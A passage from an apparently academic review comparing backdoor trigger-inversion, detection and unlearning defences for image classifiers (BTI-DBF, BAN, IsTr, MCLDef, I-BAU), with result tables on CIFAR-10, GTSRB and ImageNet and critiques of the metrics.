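Xu, Huang and colleagues judge an inversion method by feature distance (FD) and detection success rate (DSR). FD is the feature-space distance between the images the method generates and the same images with the attacker's real trigger. They compare features rather than pixels because different pixel patterns can activate the same backdoor. DSR, as before, is the share of trials in which the method identifies the true target label.

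The comparison on CIFAR-10 covers BTI-DBF and five other methods. Three of these, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, appeared earlier. Pixel, from *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), minimises the changes to individual pixels directly, without a mask. THTP searches for a varied set of candidate triggers. Each cell gives FD, then DSR in per cent.

| FD / DSR | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD | Label-consistent | BppAttack |
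|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 8.20 / 100 | 6.49 / 100 | 0.41 / 16 | 0.09 / 18 | 0.09 / 100 | 11.75 / 16 |
| Pixel | 71.12 / 100 | 3.24 / 100 | 0.36 / 16 | 0.10 / 16 | 0.14 / 100 | 12.31 / 22 |
| THTP | 24.51 / 100 | 5.39 / 96 | 0.31 / 28 | 0.09 / 24 | 0.11 / 94 | 12.24 / 18 |
| FeatureRE | 22.52 / 82 | 33.10 / 92 | 0.85 / 18 | 0.13 / 22 | 0.24 / 88 | 11.79 / 16 |
| UNICORN | 18.34 / 100 | 2.19 / 96 | 0.50 / 86 | 0.09 / 18 | 0.37 / 100 | 12.38 / 34 |
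| BTI-DBF | 7.81 / 100 | 1.79 / 100 | 0.15 / 100 | 0.03 / 100 | 0.09 / 100 | 6.38 / 98 |

BTI-DBF has the lowest FD for every attack, tied with Neural Cleanse on the label-consistent one. Its advantage is largest where the trigger isn't a fixed pattern. No other method has a DSR above 24% for IAD or 34% for BppAttack. The gain is small for BadNets. Xu, Huang and colleagues point out that BTI-DBF's FD is nearly ten times smaller than Pixel's, but the FD of Neural Cleanse, the oldest method, is within 5% of BTI-DBF's, and Neural Cleanse also identifies the right label every time.

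They also show a few generated images for BadNets, WaNet and IAD, and judge that only BTI-DBF reliably recovers the trigger's shape. The colour can be wrong, which they attribute to networks learning parts of a colour instead of the exact one.

A reviewer thought that UNICORN's DSR was much too low compared with the results in the UNICORN paper. Xu, Huang and colleagues replied that the UNICORN paper didn't use this measure. The reply is fair, because a method can have a high success rate and still choose the wrong class. If UNICORN finds a working trigger for every class, it can't identify the true target. Xu, Liu and colleagues saw this problem when they tested UNICORN for *BAN*. With the default settings, its triggers could push any network to the chosen label, so it flagged every network as backdoored, including the clean ones. FeatureRE's default limits were so tight that it didn't work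 even on BadNets. Xu, Liu and colleagues adjusted both methods before comparing them, but Xu, Huang and colleagues used the defaults, so their table may understate what FeatureRE and UNICORN can do.

### Traffic signs and ImageNet

On both GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, BTI-DBF had a DSR of at least 94% for every attack tested. The next table compares it with whichever of the other five methods had the lowest FD.

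| Dataset and attack | BTI-DBF, FD / DSR | Best other FD / its DSR | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, BadNets | 8.03 / 94 | 15.14 / 100 | Neural Cleanse |
| GTSRB, Blended | 2.74 / 96 | 4.32 / 100 | Pixel |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 0.12 / 100 | 0.27 / 28 | Pixel |
| GTSRB, IAD | 1.02 / 100 | 2.10 / 22 | Neural Cleanse |
| GTSRB, BppAttack | 1.64 / 100 | 1.06 / 24 | THTP |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 0.24 / 98 | 0.07 / 92 | Pixel |
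| ImageNet, Blended | 0.33 / 100 | 0.15 / 96 | Pixel |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 0.17 / 100 | 0.29 / 20 | Neural Cleanse |
| ImageNet, IAD | 0.29 / 100 | 0.27 / 32 | UNICORN |
| ImageNet, BppAttack | 1.76 / 94 | 1.91 / 4 | Neural Cleanse |

Xu, Huang and colleagues conclude that BTI-DBF again performs best. It has the best DSR on the harder attacks, but in four of the ten cases another method's images are closer to the real poisoned ones. For BadNets and Blended on ImageNet, Pixel's images are much closer, and it still identifies the right label in more than 90% of trials.

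### A small distance and the wrong label

For BppAttack on GTSRB and IAD on ImageNet, the method with the lowest FD usually identified the wrong target label. Xu, Huang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE produced images fairly close to the real WaNet and IAD images and still missed the target label. They left the explanation to future work, but two properties of FD can account for it.

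FD does not depend on where the decision boundary lies. In the three-feature example, suppose the head scores the original class by the sum of the first two features and the target class by the third. A clean image scores 3 against 0, and the real triggered image $(2,1,4)$ scores 3 against 4, so it gets the target label. A generated image at $(2,1,2.5)$ has an FD of 1.5 but keeps its original label, because 2.5 is less than 3. One at $(2,1,8)$ has an FD of 4 and gets the target label. BTI-DBF's objective rewards this overshooting, so its images can get the target label while being further from the real triggered images. Pixel's FD of 71.12 for BadNets, with a DSR of 100%, is probably an extreme case.

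The paper also doesn't report how far unaltered clean images are from the triggered ones, which makes an FD value hard to interpret. In the example, that distance is 4, so a method with an FD of 3.9 would have achieved almost nothing. FD values differ greatly between attacks. For IAD on CIFAR-10, the five other methods all have an FD between 0.09 and 0.13 and a DSR between 16% and 24%. They may have come close to the real trigger, but their low DSR makes it more likely that unaltered images are themselves about 0.1 away. FD is therefore useful for comparing methods on one attack, but much less useful for judging whether any of them found the trigger.

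### What the mask adds

When Xu, Huang and colleagues fixed the mask at 0, DSR on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply but stayed above the 10% expected from guessing. A backdoor moves features a long way with a limited change to the image, so the generator sometimes finds it without help from the mask. In the other trials, it presumably found something like the adversarial change in the example.

The learned mask had a less uniform effect on FD. It lowered FD from 0.41 to 0.15 for WaNet, from 0.13 to 0.03 for IAD and from 10.34 to 6.38 for BppAttack. For BadNets, FD fell only from 8.33 to 7.81, and for the label-consistent attack it stayed at 0.09. For Blended, it rose from 1.53 to 1.79, although DSR also improved. So for half of the attacks, the mask helped the generator reach the right label without bringing its images much closer to the real ones.

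The experiment doesn't show whether the mask would help other inversion methods. A reviewer asked the team to add it to one, such as UNICORN, and the team replied that the result would be formally the same as BTI-DBF. That reply isn't convincing, because UNICORN searches for a trigger for each class and BTI-DBF doesn't. CSO later did something similar by adding class-specific masks to Neural Cleanse and other detectors, which improved detection in most cases.

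### Sensitivity to the settings

Xu, Huang and colleagues varied $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and values between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best DSR for all five attacks. A smaller limit may leave too little room for the trigger, and a larger one gives the generator more ways to move the remaining features without using the trigger. They advise defenders to choose $\tau$ according to their needs or their knowledge of likely attacks. But a defender who doesn't know the target label can't calculate DSR, so can't use it to tune $\tau$ on a suspect network. The best range might also be different for triggers unlike those in the five attacks.

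Results improved as the number of clean images increased from 1% to 9% of the training set, but they were still good at 1%, which is 500 images, or 50 per class.

On three other architectures (VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer), DSR ranged from 88% to 100% across five attacks, with the lowest value for WaNet on the transformer.

In independent timings on CIFAR-10, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured 76.9 seconds for BTI-DBF, roughly in line with the 60 seconds that Xu, Huang and colleagues report, and 297.7 seconds for FeatureRE. On their 200-class ImageNet subset, BTI-DBF took 5,792.5 seconds (about 1.6 hours) without pre-training. FeatureRE needed more than two hours for a single class, so a full scan would take over 400 hours. BTI-DBF's running time still grows with the size of the images and the network, but it is much faster than FeatureRE when there are many classes.

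### What DSR leaves untested

Each DSR comes from 50 trials, five on each of only ten networks. If the five runs on a network always agree, a DSR of 100% means ten successes out of ten, which a method with a true success rate of 75% would achieve about 6% of the time. Near-perfect results on all six attacks make such luck unlikely, but differences of a few points mean little.

DSR also applies only to all-to-one attacks, where a single label can stand out. BTI-DBF should suit all-to-all attacks well because it doesn't assume a single target, but Xu, Huang and colleagues tested it on such attacks only by trying to remove the backdoor.

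All the networks in the test had backdoors, so DSR can't show what the generator finds in a clean one. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* gives the example of a clean face dataset in which one person wears the same unusual glasses in all of their pictures, so the glasses may become a trigger for that person's label. BTI-DBF should not pick out the glasses as a trigger, because they help the network recognise this person and so should count as benign features. To confirm this, one would have to run the method on clean networks and check how strongly the generated images concentrate on one label.

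### Later comparisons

Xu, Liu and colleagues included clean networks when they compared the methods as detectors on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for BTI-DBF, BTI-DBF\*, the other methods and their own detector, BAN, along with how many of the 120 networks each classified correctly.

| Networks flagged, out of 20 | Clean | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD | BppAttack | Correct, out of 120 |
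|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 94 |
| UNICORN | 6 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 11 | 17 | 99 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 20 | 71 |
| BTI-DBF\* | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 116 |
| BAN | 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 118 |

The original BTI-DBF classified no more networks correctly than Neural Cleanse, and the two failed on different attacks. With the penalty, BTI-DBF\* did much better than FeatureRE and UNICORN, which suggests that the generator works well when the mask leaves it something to change. Xu, Liu and colleagues made this repair while proposing a rival method, and BTI-DBF\* performs nearly as well as that method.

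On traffic signs, BTI-DBF\* flagged all 20 networks with BadNets backdoors, all 20 with IAD, 18 of 20 with WaNet and 14 of 20 with BppAttack. The original method had a DSR of 100% for BppAttack on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, Mirzaei and colleagues likewise measured accuracies for BTI-DBF on IAD and WaNet that were well below its DSR of 100% for both attacks. Identifying the target of a network known to have a backdoor appears to be easier than deciding whether a network has one.

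These comparisons measure detection. Xu, Liu and colleagues didn't measure FD, so their results don't show whether BTI-DBF's generated images resemble the real poisoned ones more closely than other methods' images do.

BAN does not use a generator. It multiplies each neuron's weights and biases by factors close to 1 (between 0.7 and 1.3 on CIFAR-10), chosen to maximize the network's error on clean images. In a clean network the errors are spread over many classes, while in a backdoored one they tend to fall on the target label, because the backdoor neurons provide a shortcut to it. BAN then strengthens this concentration by passing only the remaining features of the disturbed network to the head, and flags the network if the predictions concentrate on one label. On CIFAR-10 this took 56 seconds. BAN reveals the target label but produces no triggered images, so a defender who wants to see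 the trigger, or to retrain the network on examples of it, still needs an inversion method.

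## Backdoors whose features resemble benign ones

FeatureRE, EX-RAY, CSO and BTI-DBF all assume that triggered images lie apart from clean ones, including clean images of the target class, in a network's internal feature space. Researchers call this assumption latent separability. Xu, Huang and colleagues concede that BTI-DBF relies on it "to some extent".

BTI-DBF needs the backdoor to use features that clean images don't need, because its mask sorts features one at a time. Suppose a network has two features and two classes. Truck images have the features (4, 0), airplane images have (0, 4), and the head picks the class with the larger feature. A trigger changes a truck's features to (4, 5), so the network predicts "airplane". The triggered image is clearly separate from the clean ones, at a distance of 5 from the trucks and 4.1 from the airplanes. But clean images need both features, so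 the correct mask is (1, 1), which marks both as benign and leaves the generator nothing to change.

If the trigger instead changed the truck's features to (0, 4), the head would process the triggered image exactly like an airplane. A defender who studied the features could not tell this trigger from a natural feature of airplanes. Real backdoors fall between these extremes. Some are also hard to separate because they barely change the features.

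### Plain patches leave weak traces

BadNets is the oldest and simplest of the six attacks, and its designers did not try to hide it in feature space. Even so, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that feature-space methods often do worse on it than Neural Cleanse, a pixel-space method. They trained 20 networks per attack on each of three architectures (ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet121). The table gives totals across all three.

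| Networks flagged, out of 60 | Clean | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF\* | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse found more BadNets and Blended backdoors than FeatureRE, UNICORN or BTI-DBF\*.

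Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that newer methods miss some BadNets backdoors because their constraints favour strong backdoor features, while those of BadNets are weak. Across four networks per attack, the remaining-feature loss was much smaller for BadNets than for WaNet, IAD or BppAttack. The explanation is plausible, since a small patch changes little of the image and a few filters may be enough to recognise it. It best fits the results for FeatureRE, which found 10 fewer BadNets backdoors than Neural Cleanse. BTI-DBF\* found only three fewer, and the original BTI-DBF did badly on BadNets largely because its mask collapsed.

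A weak trace differs from a trace that resembles the target class. In the CSO experiments, BadNets images were no closer to the target class than ordinary images of other classes, while BppAttack images were more than twice as close. Yet BTI-DBF detects BppAttack easily and BadNets poorly. The two sets of networks differed, but the comparison suggests that a mask can work despite some resemblance if the trigger strongly affects the features.

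### Attacks meant to reduce the separation

Adap-Blend (also called Adap-Blended) is a version of the Blended attack that makes the trigger a less reliable sign of the target label during training. The network is then less likely to separate triggered images from clean ones in feature space.

SSDT uses a trigger that varies from image to image and changes the label only for images of one victim class, rather than for any image. A network with this backdoor has to combine evidence of the trigger with evidence of the victim class, so the features that activate the backdoor are close to benign ones.

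Xu, Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 and concluded that BAN resists them while other methods fail. For SSDT, this is true of Neural Cleanse and TABOR, neither of which flagged any network. But Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of the 20 networks with the Adap-Blend backdoor, and TABOR flagged 15. (The table of results labels this attack Adap-Patch, although the settings describe a blended Hello Kitty picture.)

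Neural Cleanse's failure on SSDT is also weak evidence about latent separability, because Neural Cleanse doesn't use features. It would probably miss a trigger that changes predictions for only one class, even if the backdoor's features were easy to separate.

### An attack aimed at the feature mask

Xu, Huang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, BTI-DBF. Its mask objective assumes that the network misclassifies clean images when it uses only the remaining features. Their attack, Adaptive BadNets, lets the network classify clean images correctly from those features too.

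The table shows results for two defences on CIFAR-10. One unlearns the triggers that BTI-DBF generates. The other leaves the network unchanged and trains a second generator to remove triggers from incoming images. Each cell gives benign accuracy (BA), then attack success rate (ASR), in per cent.

| BA / ASR | No defence | Cleaning the images | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.8 / 99.9 | 90.3 / 1.2 | 92.0 / 1.4 |
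| Adap-Blended | 94.7 / 81.5 | 90.5 / 4.8 | 92.3 / 1.9 |
| Adaptive BadNets | 92.5 / 100.0 | 89.7 / 5.3 | 91.1 / 0.8 |

Both defences still work, although cleaning the images leaves about 5% of the triggers effective instead of 1%. Before any defence is applied, Adap-Blended has a lower attack success rate than the ordinary Blended attack, which reached 97.3% in the same experiments. Reducing the separation between benign and backdoor features may therefore make the attack less reliable, though the two attacks may differ in other ways.

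Adaptive BadNets probably fails because it targets one particular mask. The attacker computes a mask and adjusts the network to it, but the defender then learns a new mask on the adjusted network. In the unlearning defence, this happens in each of five rounds. The attack is therefore a rather weak test of whether an attacker can defeat a learned mask.

Ordinary BadNets networks can have the same property even though the attacker does nothing to produce it, and BTI-DBF\* still flagged most of them. So the generator may not need remaining features that mislead the head.

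These results are only indirect evidence about inversion. Xu, Huang and colleagues report no DSR for either attack, and a low ASR after retraining doesn't prove that the generated triggers were accurate. According to *Isolate Trigger*, even random images can serve as triggers for unlearning if the defender knows which class has the backdoor.

### Triggers hidden among a face's features

*Isolate Trigger* studies attacks in which the trigger overlaps with source features, meaning the features that make an image belong to its own class, such as a person's eyes and hair. It tests two of these attacks on a network that recognises 83 celebrities.

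CASSOCK places its trigger, here a coloured square, over the person's facial features, and the attack is meant to work only on images from chosen source classes. HCB's backdoor isn't tied to any particular class. It depends on an innocent feature that people in every class can share, and in these experiments the trigger is a smile. A smile is a natural facial feature, but the network doesn't need it to tell people apart.

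The next table shows the number of backdoored classes that three older inversion methods found. GangSweep trains a generative network to produce triggers, and MESA is designed to recover a distribution of triggers instead of a single one. In the first two rows, the trigger is a pattern of faint stripes over the whole image.

| Backdoored classes found (%) | Neural Cleanse | GangSweep | MESA |
|---|---|---|---|
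| Stripes, handwritten digits | 11 | 78 | 50 |
| Stripes, traffic signs | 10 | 81 | 19 |
| CASSOCK, faces | 95 | 56 | 50 |
| HCB, faces | 72 | 62 | 60 |

Neural Cleanse did far worse on the stripes than on CASSOCK, so a large trigger seems to be a bigger problem for it than one that overlaps with a face. It can also find the right class without finding the trigger. On the face data, the patterns it produced tended to look like a face instead of the trigger, but they still changed the labels of 99% of images for both CASSOCK and HCB.

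The experiments measure overlap in the image and its effect on detection. They don't measure distances in feature space, so they don't show how much either attack reduces latent separability.

### Adding noise to the weights

If features don't separate the backdoor clearly, a defender can look for it in the network's weights. BAN does this in three steps.

It first adds noise to the weights and biases. A neuron with weights $w$, bias $b$ and input $h$ normally outputs $\sigma(w^\top h+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. BAN replaces this with

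$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,w^\top h+(1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

and chooses the values $\delta$ and $\xi$ for all neurons together so that the loss on clean images is as high as possible. No value may exceed a limit $\varepsilon$, because larger changes would simply destroy the network. Xu, Liu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, 0.2 for Tiny-ImageNet and 0.1 for their ImageNet subset. The search starts from random values and takes 30 gradient steps.

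Suppose one neuron in a backdoored network detects the trigger. It computes a weighted input $u$ and outputs $u-2$, or 0 if that is negative. The network adds 10 times this output to the target class's score. On a clean image $u=1.6$, so the neuron outputs 0, and the correct class wins with a score of 5 against 0. With noise of up to 30%, $u$ can rise to 2.08 and the bias can change from −2 to −1.4. The neuron then outputs 0.68, which adds 6.8 to the target class's score, so the clean image gets the target label.

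The effect of the noise varied a lot from run to run, which Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute to the random starting values. The example suggests that these values may matter because small changes to the neuron's weights have no effect on the loss while its output is 0. The search then has no gradient to follow, so it can exploit the neuron only if the random start has already pushed its output above 0.

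To make the result more stable, BAN's second step learns a feature mask $m$ on the original network, with the size penalty that BTI-DBF\* also uses. In the third step, BAN passes clean images through the noisy feature extractor, written here as $S_a'$, and gives the head only the remaining features:

$$S_b\big(S_a'(x)\odot(1-m)\big)$$

BAN then checks whether the predictions concentrate on one label. For an all-to-all backdoor, the defender checks this for each original class separately. The two searches together use 1% of the training images, or 500 on CIFAR-10.

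In tests, adding the mask to the noise lowered accuracy sharply in backdoored networks but hardly changed it in clean ones. The clearest evidence that the noise helps comes from the small fully connected networks, where the mask alone was hardly enough to distinguish a BadNets backdoor from a clean network. After the full procedure, the backdoored network gave the target label to 3,607 of 5,000 clean validation images, compared with 419 for the clean network. An even spread over ten classes would give each label 500 images.

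BAN correctly classified 97.2% of the 360 networks in the three-architecture comparison and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. BTI-DBF\* classified 86.4% correctly. BAN did worse than Neural Cleanse only on Blended, where it missed five of 60 networks. On Tiny-ImageNet and the ImageNet subset, it flagged all 40 networks with WaNet or IAD backdoors and none of the 20 clean ones. It also found 18 of 20 label-consistent backdoors.

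There is less evidence that BAN works against attackers who know the method. Xu, Liu and colleagues say that BAN resists Adap-Blend and SSDT because it analyses the network's parameters instead of relying on the difference between benign and backdoor features. But both attacks target latent separability, and neither tries to stop noisy weights from sending clean images to the target label. BAN's threat model lets the attacker control training, so an attacker could try to remove that behaviour directly. It is also unclear why BAN should work so well on SSDT, since SSDT's trigger affects only one class in ten and one might expect the noise to push only that class towards the target label.

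### Keeping source features out of the search

*Isolate Trigger* still inverts triggers in the image but changes the search objective. It argues that an ordinary search for "Hugh Jackman" draws Hugh Jackman's face because networks train for many more epochs on class features than on a trigger, so gradients lead to the face first. The method, IsTr, tries to avoid the features of both the target person and the person in the image.

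Its first stage, called Steps, does not use a target label. For each clean image, it trains a generator to produce a pattern that supports the image's current label, then reverses the sign of the pattern and adds it to the image. The reversed pattern moves the image away from its own class without adding features of another class. This reasoning holds best if the network responds almost linearly near the image, because otherwise reversing a pattern may not reverse its effect.

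IsTr then records the new label and repeats this for the other clean images. For each original class, a clustering algorithm divides the possible new labels into those that many images change to and those that few change to. A label in the first group suggests a backdoor from that original class. Because Steps doesn't search for each target class separately, it took about half a second per face image, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

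Steps finds suspicious classes but doesn't reproduce triggers precisely enough for repairs. The second stage, the Differential-Middle-Slice (DMS), builds a mask over the image that limits where a trigger may appear. The defender trains a separate clean network $f_s$ on the available clean images. IsTr then changes the image $x$ at one location, giving $x_i$, and measures how strongly the suspect network $f$ responds in comparison with $f_s$:

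$$E_i=\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|_2-\|f_s(x)-f_s(x_i)\|_2$$

It keeps the locations where $E_i$ lies between two thresholds (for illustration, 0.2 and 0.6) and sets the others close to zero.

| Location | Response of $f$ | Response of $f_s$ | $E_i$ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | No |
| Trigger | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Background | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | No |

If $f_s$ recognised faces as well as $f$ does, the subtraction would remove the eyes by itself. But $f_s$ learns from only a few images, so it will usually respond to the eyes less than $f$ does. The eyes then stay above the trigger after the subtraction, and the upper threshold has to remove them. IsTr then runs the search again inside the mask.

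With both stages, IsTr found 99% of the backdoored classes for CASSOCK and HCB and 83% for the stripes on traffic signs. The trigger it reconstructed for CASSOCK was closer to the real one than Neural Cleanse's, with an average pixel difference of 0.07 against 0.15. The mask slows the search to 541 seconds per face image, so IsTr uses the mask only on classes that Steps has flagged. On a digit network with four backdoors, IsTr found 86% of the backdoored classes.

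IsTr assumes that the network responds to the trigger less strongly than to class features and more strongly than to noise. This assumption replaces latent separability. The defender has to choose a threshold for each comparison without knowing how strong the trigger is, and *Isolate Trigger* gives no values for them. The paper compares IsTr only with methods from 2019 and 2020, leaving out BTI-DBF and BAN, and doesn't test it on WaNet, IAD or BppAttack.

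A bigger reason for doubt is that IsTr's patterns also sent 81% of digits, 74% of traffic signs and 90% of faces to a single class in networks without a planted backdoor. *Isolate Trigger* calls these natural backdoors and recommends repairing them too, which is reasonable for a network in a car. But pushing an image away from its own class apparently doesn't guarantee that the search finds a planted trigger. IsTr's count of new labels may instead reflect one of the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in clean networks.

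### How precisely the trigger must match

Apart from feature resemblance, inversion also depends on how much the trigger can change before it stops working. In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured this tolerance as the smallest change to the trigger that stops the network from giving the target label, averaged over images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected backdoors better when tolerance was higher, and tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in its AUC. A tolerant backdoor responds to many patterns near the real trigger, so gradient descent can start from many places and still reach one that works. With an intolerant backdoor, the search has to start close to the trigger and take small steps to avoid jumping over it. When Zhu and colleagues made BadNets backdoors less tolerant, Neural Cleanse's AUC on one CIFAR-10 architecture fell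 from 79.9% to 54.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the Pixel method's fell from 91.8% to 80.2%. The four inversion methods in these tests, Neural Cleanse, TABOR, K-Arm and Pixel, all search the image directly. BTI-DBF's generator also learns by gradient descent, so it may have the same weakness even when its mask separates the features correctly.

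## Removing a backdoor by unlearning the generated triggers

A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can use it to repair the network through unlearning. They add the trigger to clean images, keep the correct labels and continue training, so that the network learns to ignore the trigger. If inversion returned something other than the real trigger, the backdoor may still work afterwards.

### Why unlearning needs a trigger

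Neural Cleanse proposed using its reconstructed triggers for unlearning, input filtering, and neuron pruning. According to *Isolate Trigger*, unlearning preserved accuracy better than pruning and reduced the attack success rate to below 6.7%.

Fine-tuning on clean images alone often fails to remove a backdoor because a neuron that outputs 0 on every clean image has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights around it. When the trigger is present, the neuron fires and the network predicts the wrong label, so gradient descent can change those weights.

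Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, repaired the features as well as the labels. In plots of five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, they saw that triggered images formed a cluster of their own. Their method, MCLDef, inverts a trigger as Neural Cleanse does, assuming that the defender already knows the target label. It then moves the features of triggered images back towards those of clean images by minimising, for each image,

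$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z_c)/T}}{e^{s(z,z_c)/T}+e^{s(z,z_p)/T}}$$

Here $z$ is the triggered image's feature vector in the network under repair, $z_p$ is its feature vector in the original backdoored network, and $z_c$ is the clean image's feature vector in the original network. The function $s$ is cosine similarity, and the constant $T$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With $T=0.5$, the loss is 1.62 when $z$ has similarity 0.2 to $z_c$ and 0.9 to $z_p$. If the repair swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.22.

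Yue and colleagues report cutting ASR by up to 95.79% using 5% of the clean data, while losing less than 2% accuracy in most cases. All five attacks in their tests use fixed patterns, which Neural Cleanse's formula can represent. A defender facing WaNet or IAD needs a better source of triggered images.

### The loss in BTI-DBF (U)

BTI-DBF (U) takes its triggered images from the generator $G_\theta$. Xu, Huang and colleagues keep the generator fixed and adjust the network's weights $w$ to solve

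$$\min_w\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[L(f_w(x),y)+L(f_w(G_\theta(x)),y)+\|S_a(x)-S_a(G_\theta(x))\|\Big]$$

The clean-image loss, $L(f_w(x),y)$, preserves normal accuracy. The triggered-image loss, $L(f_w(G_\theta(x)),y)$, trains the network to give altered images their correct labels. The last term, a feature distance, pulls each altered image's features towards those of the original. The loss doesn't use the target label, so it works for both all-to-one and all-to-all backdoors. It doesn't use the feature mask either, so the mask affects the repair only through the images that the generator makes.

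The three-feature example from earlier shows what the feature distance adds. A clean image has features $(2,1,0)$, and its triggered version has $(2,1,4)$. The head scores the correct class by the sum of the first two features and the target class by the third. The network could unlearn the trigger by halving the head's weight on the third feature or by making the feature extractor respond less to the trigger.

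| State of the network | Triggered features | Clean-image loss | Triggered-image loss | Feature distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | (2, 1, 4) | 0.05 | 1.31 | 4.0 | 5.36 |
| Head's weight halved | (2, 1, 4) | 0.05 | 0.31 | 4.0 | 4.36 |
| Extractor responds less | (2, 1, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

Halving the weight gives the triggered image its correct label, but a trigger strong enough to double the third feature would bring the target label back. Minimising the feature distance tends to repair the extractor instead, so less of the backdoor should remain. However, halving all the features also halves the distance without removing the backdoor, because the head can compensate with larger weights. MCLDef avoids this by comparing only the directions of feature vectors.

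### Repeating the inversion

Xu, Huang and colleagues run the procedure five times. In each round, they reset the mask to 0 and relearn it for 20 iterations, train the generator for 30, and fine-tune the network for 20 with a step size of 0.001. The published algorithm doesn't reset the generator, so the generator presumably keeps its weights from the previous round. On CIFAR-10, every step uses the same 2,500 clean images. If an iteration is one pass through them, the network trains on each image 100 times.

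A single round of unlearning can leave part of the backdoor in place because the generator reproduces the trigger only approximately. Suppose the real trigger is a 2×2 square and the generator produces only its upper two pixels. After unlearning, the network ignores the upper pixels but may still react to the lower ones. In the next round, the upper pixels no longer change the remaining features much, so training tends to push the generator toward the lower ones.

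The next table shows the separate contributions of repetition and the mask on CIFAR-10. It leaves out the label-consistent attack because the paper's tables give conflicting figures for it.

| BA / ASR (%) | No defence | One round | No mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.8 / 99.9 | 92.4 / 21.5 | 91.4 / 35.1 | 92.0 / 1.4 |
| Blended | 93.1 / 97.3 | 92.7 / 31.8 | 92.5 / 18.6 | 91.6 / 7.9 |
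| WaNet | 94.5 / 99.6 | 92.5 / 10.5 | 91.3 / 28.4 | 90.8 / 0.9 |
| IAD | 94.1 / 99.4 | 92.0 / 6.8 | 91.7 / 33.9 | 91.9 / 1.2 |
| BppAttack | 93.9 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 42.3 | 92.6 / 84.4 | 91.0 / 5.0 |

An ASR near 1% is about as low as it can go here, because the repaired networks misclassify 8% to 9% of clean images. If those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 1% of images would get the target label without any trigger. The ASR falls to this level for BadNets, WaNet and IAD. It stays higher for Blended and BppAttack, so those two triggers still have some effect.

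Five rounds also involve five times as much fine-tuning as one, so the gain from repetition could come partly from the extra training. Fine-tuning for five rounds on the first generator's images would have separated the two effects. The version without a mask apparently kept all five rounds, since it is compared with results from the repeated version, but it left ASR between 19% and 84%. This suggests that more training is not enough when the generated images are poor.

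Xu, Huang and colleagues write that removing the mask may lower benign accuracy in all cases. In their unlearning results, however, benign accuracy was higher without the mask on three of the five attacks in the table. On BppAttack it was 1.6 points higher, presumably because unlearning that hardly affects the backdoor also does little damage to benign accuracy.

### Results beyond CIFAR-10

The following table gives the results for traffic signs and the 100-class ImageNet subset. It also includes I-BAU, which unlearns adversarial perturbations without first separating benign features.

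| BA / ASR (%) | No defence | I-BAU | BTI-DBF (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, BadNets | 97.1 / 100 | 95.7 / 0.0 | 95.4 / 0.0 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 96.6 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 0.0 | 94.8 / 0.4 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 97.9 / 100.0 | 96.4 / 0.0 | 95.6 / 0.0 |
| GTSRB, IAD | 97.2 / 99.8 | 95.6 / 0.1 | 93.6 / 0.0 |
| GTSRB, BppAttack | 97.7 / 100.0 | 95.2 / 0.0 | 94.8 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 73.2 / 100.0 | 71.6 / 98.9 | 70.5 / 7.6 |
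| ImageNet, Blended | 72.4 / 100.0 | 53.5 / 98.4 | 71.1 / 5.4 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 74.4 / 99.9 | 72.9 / 95.9 | 70.4 / 3.4 |
| ImageNet, IAD | 73.8 / 99.8 | 54.6 / 15.2 | 69.9 / 5.5 |
| ImageNet, BppAttack | 63.3 / 99.8 | 58.9 / 96.1 | 60.7 / 8.6 |

On traffic signs, I-BAU removes the backdoors as well as BTI-DBF (U) does and keeps slightly more accuracy for every attack. The evidence for preferring BTI-DBF (U) comes from ImageNet, where I-BAU fails. Xu, Huang and colleagues ran I-BAU with its default settings, so tuning might have helped it. BTI-DBF (U) also leaves more of the backdoor on ImageNet than an ASR below 10% suggests, because with 100 classes and about 70% accuracy, chance errors would send only about 0.3% of images to the target label.

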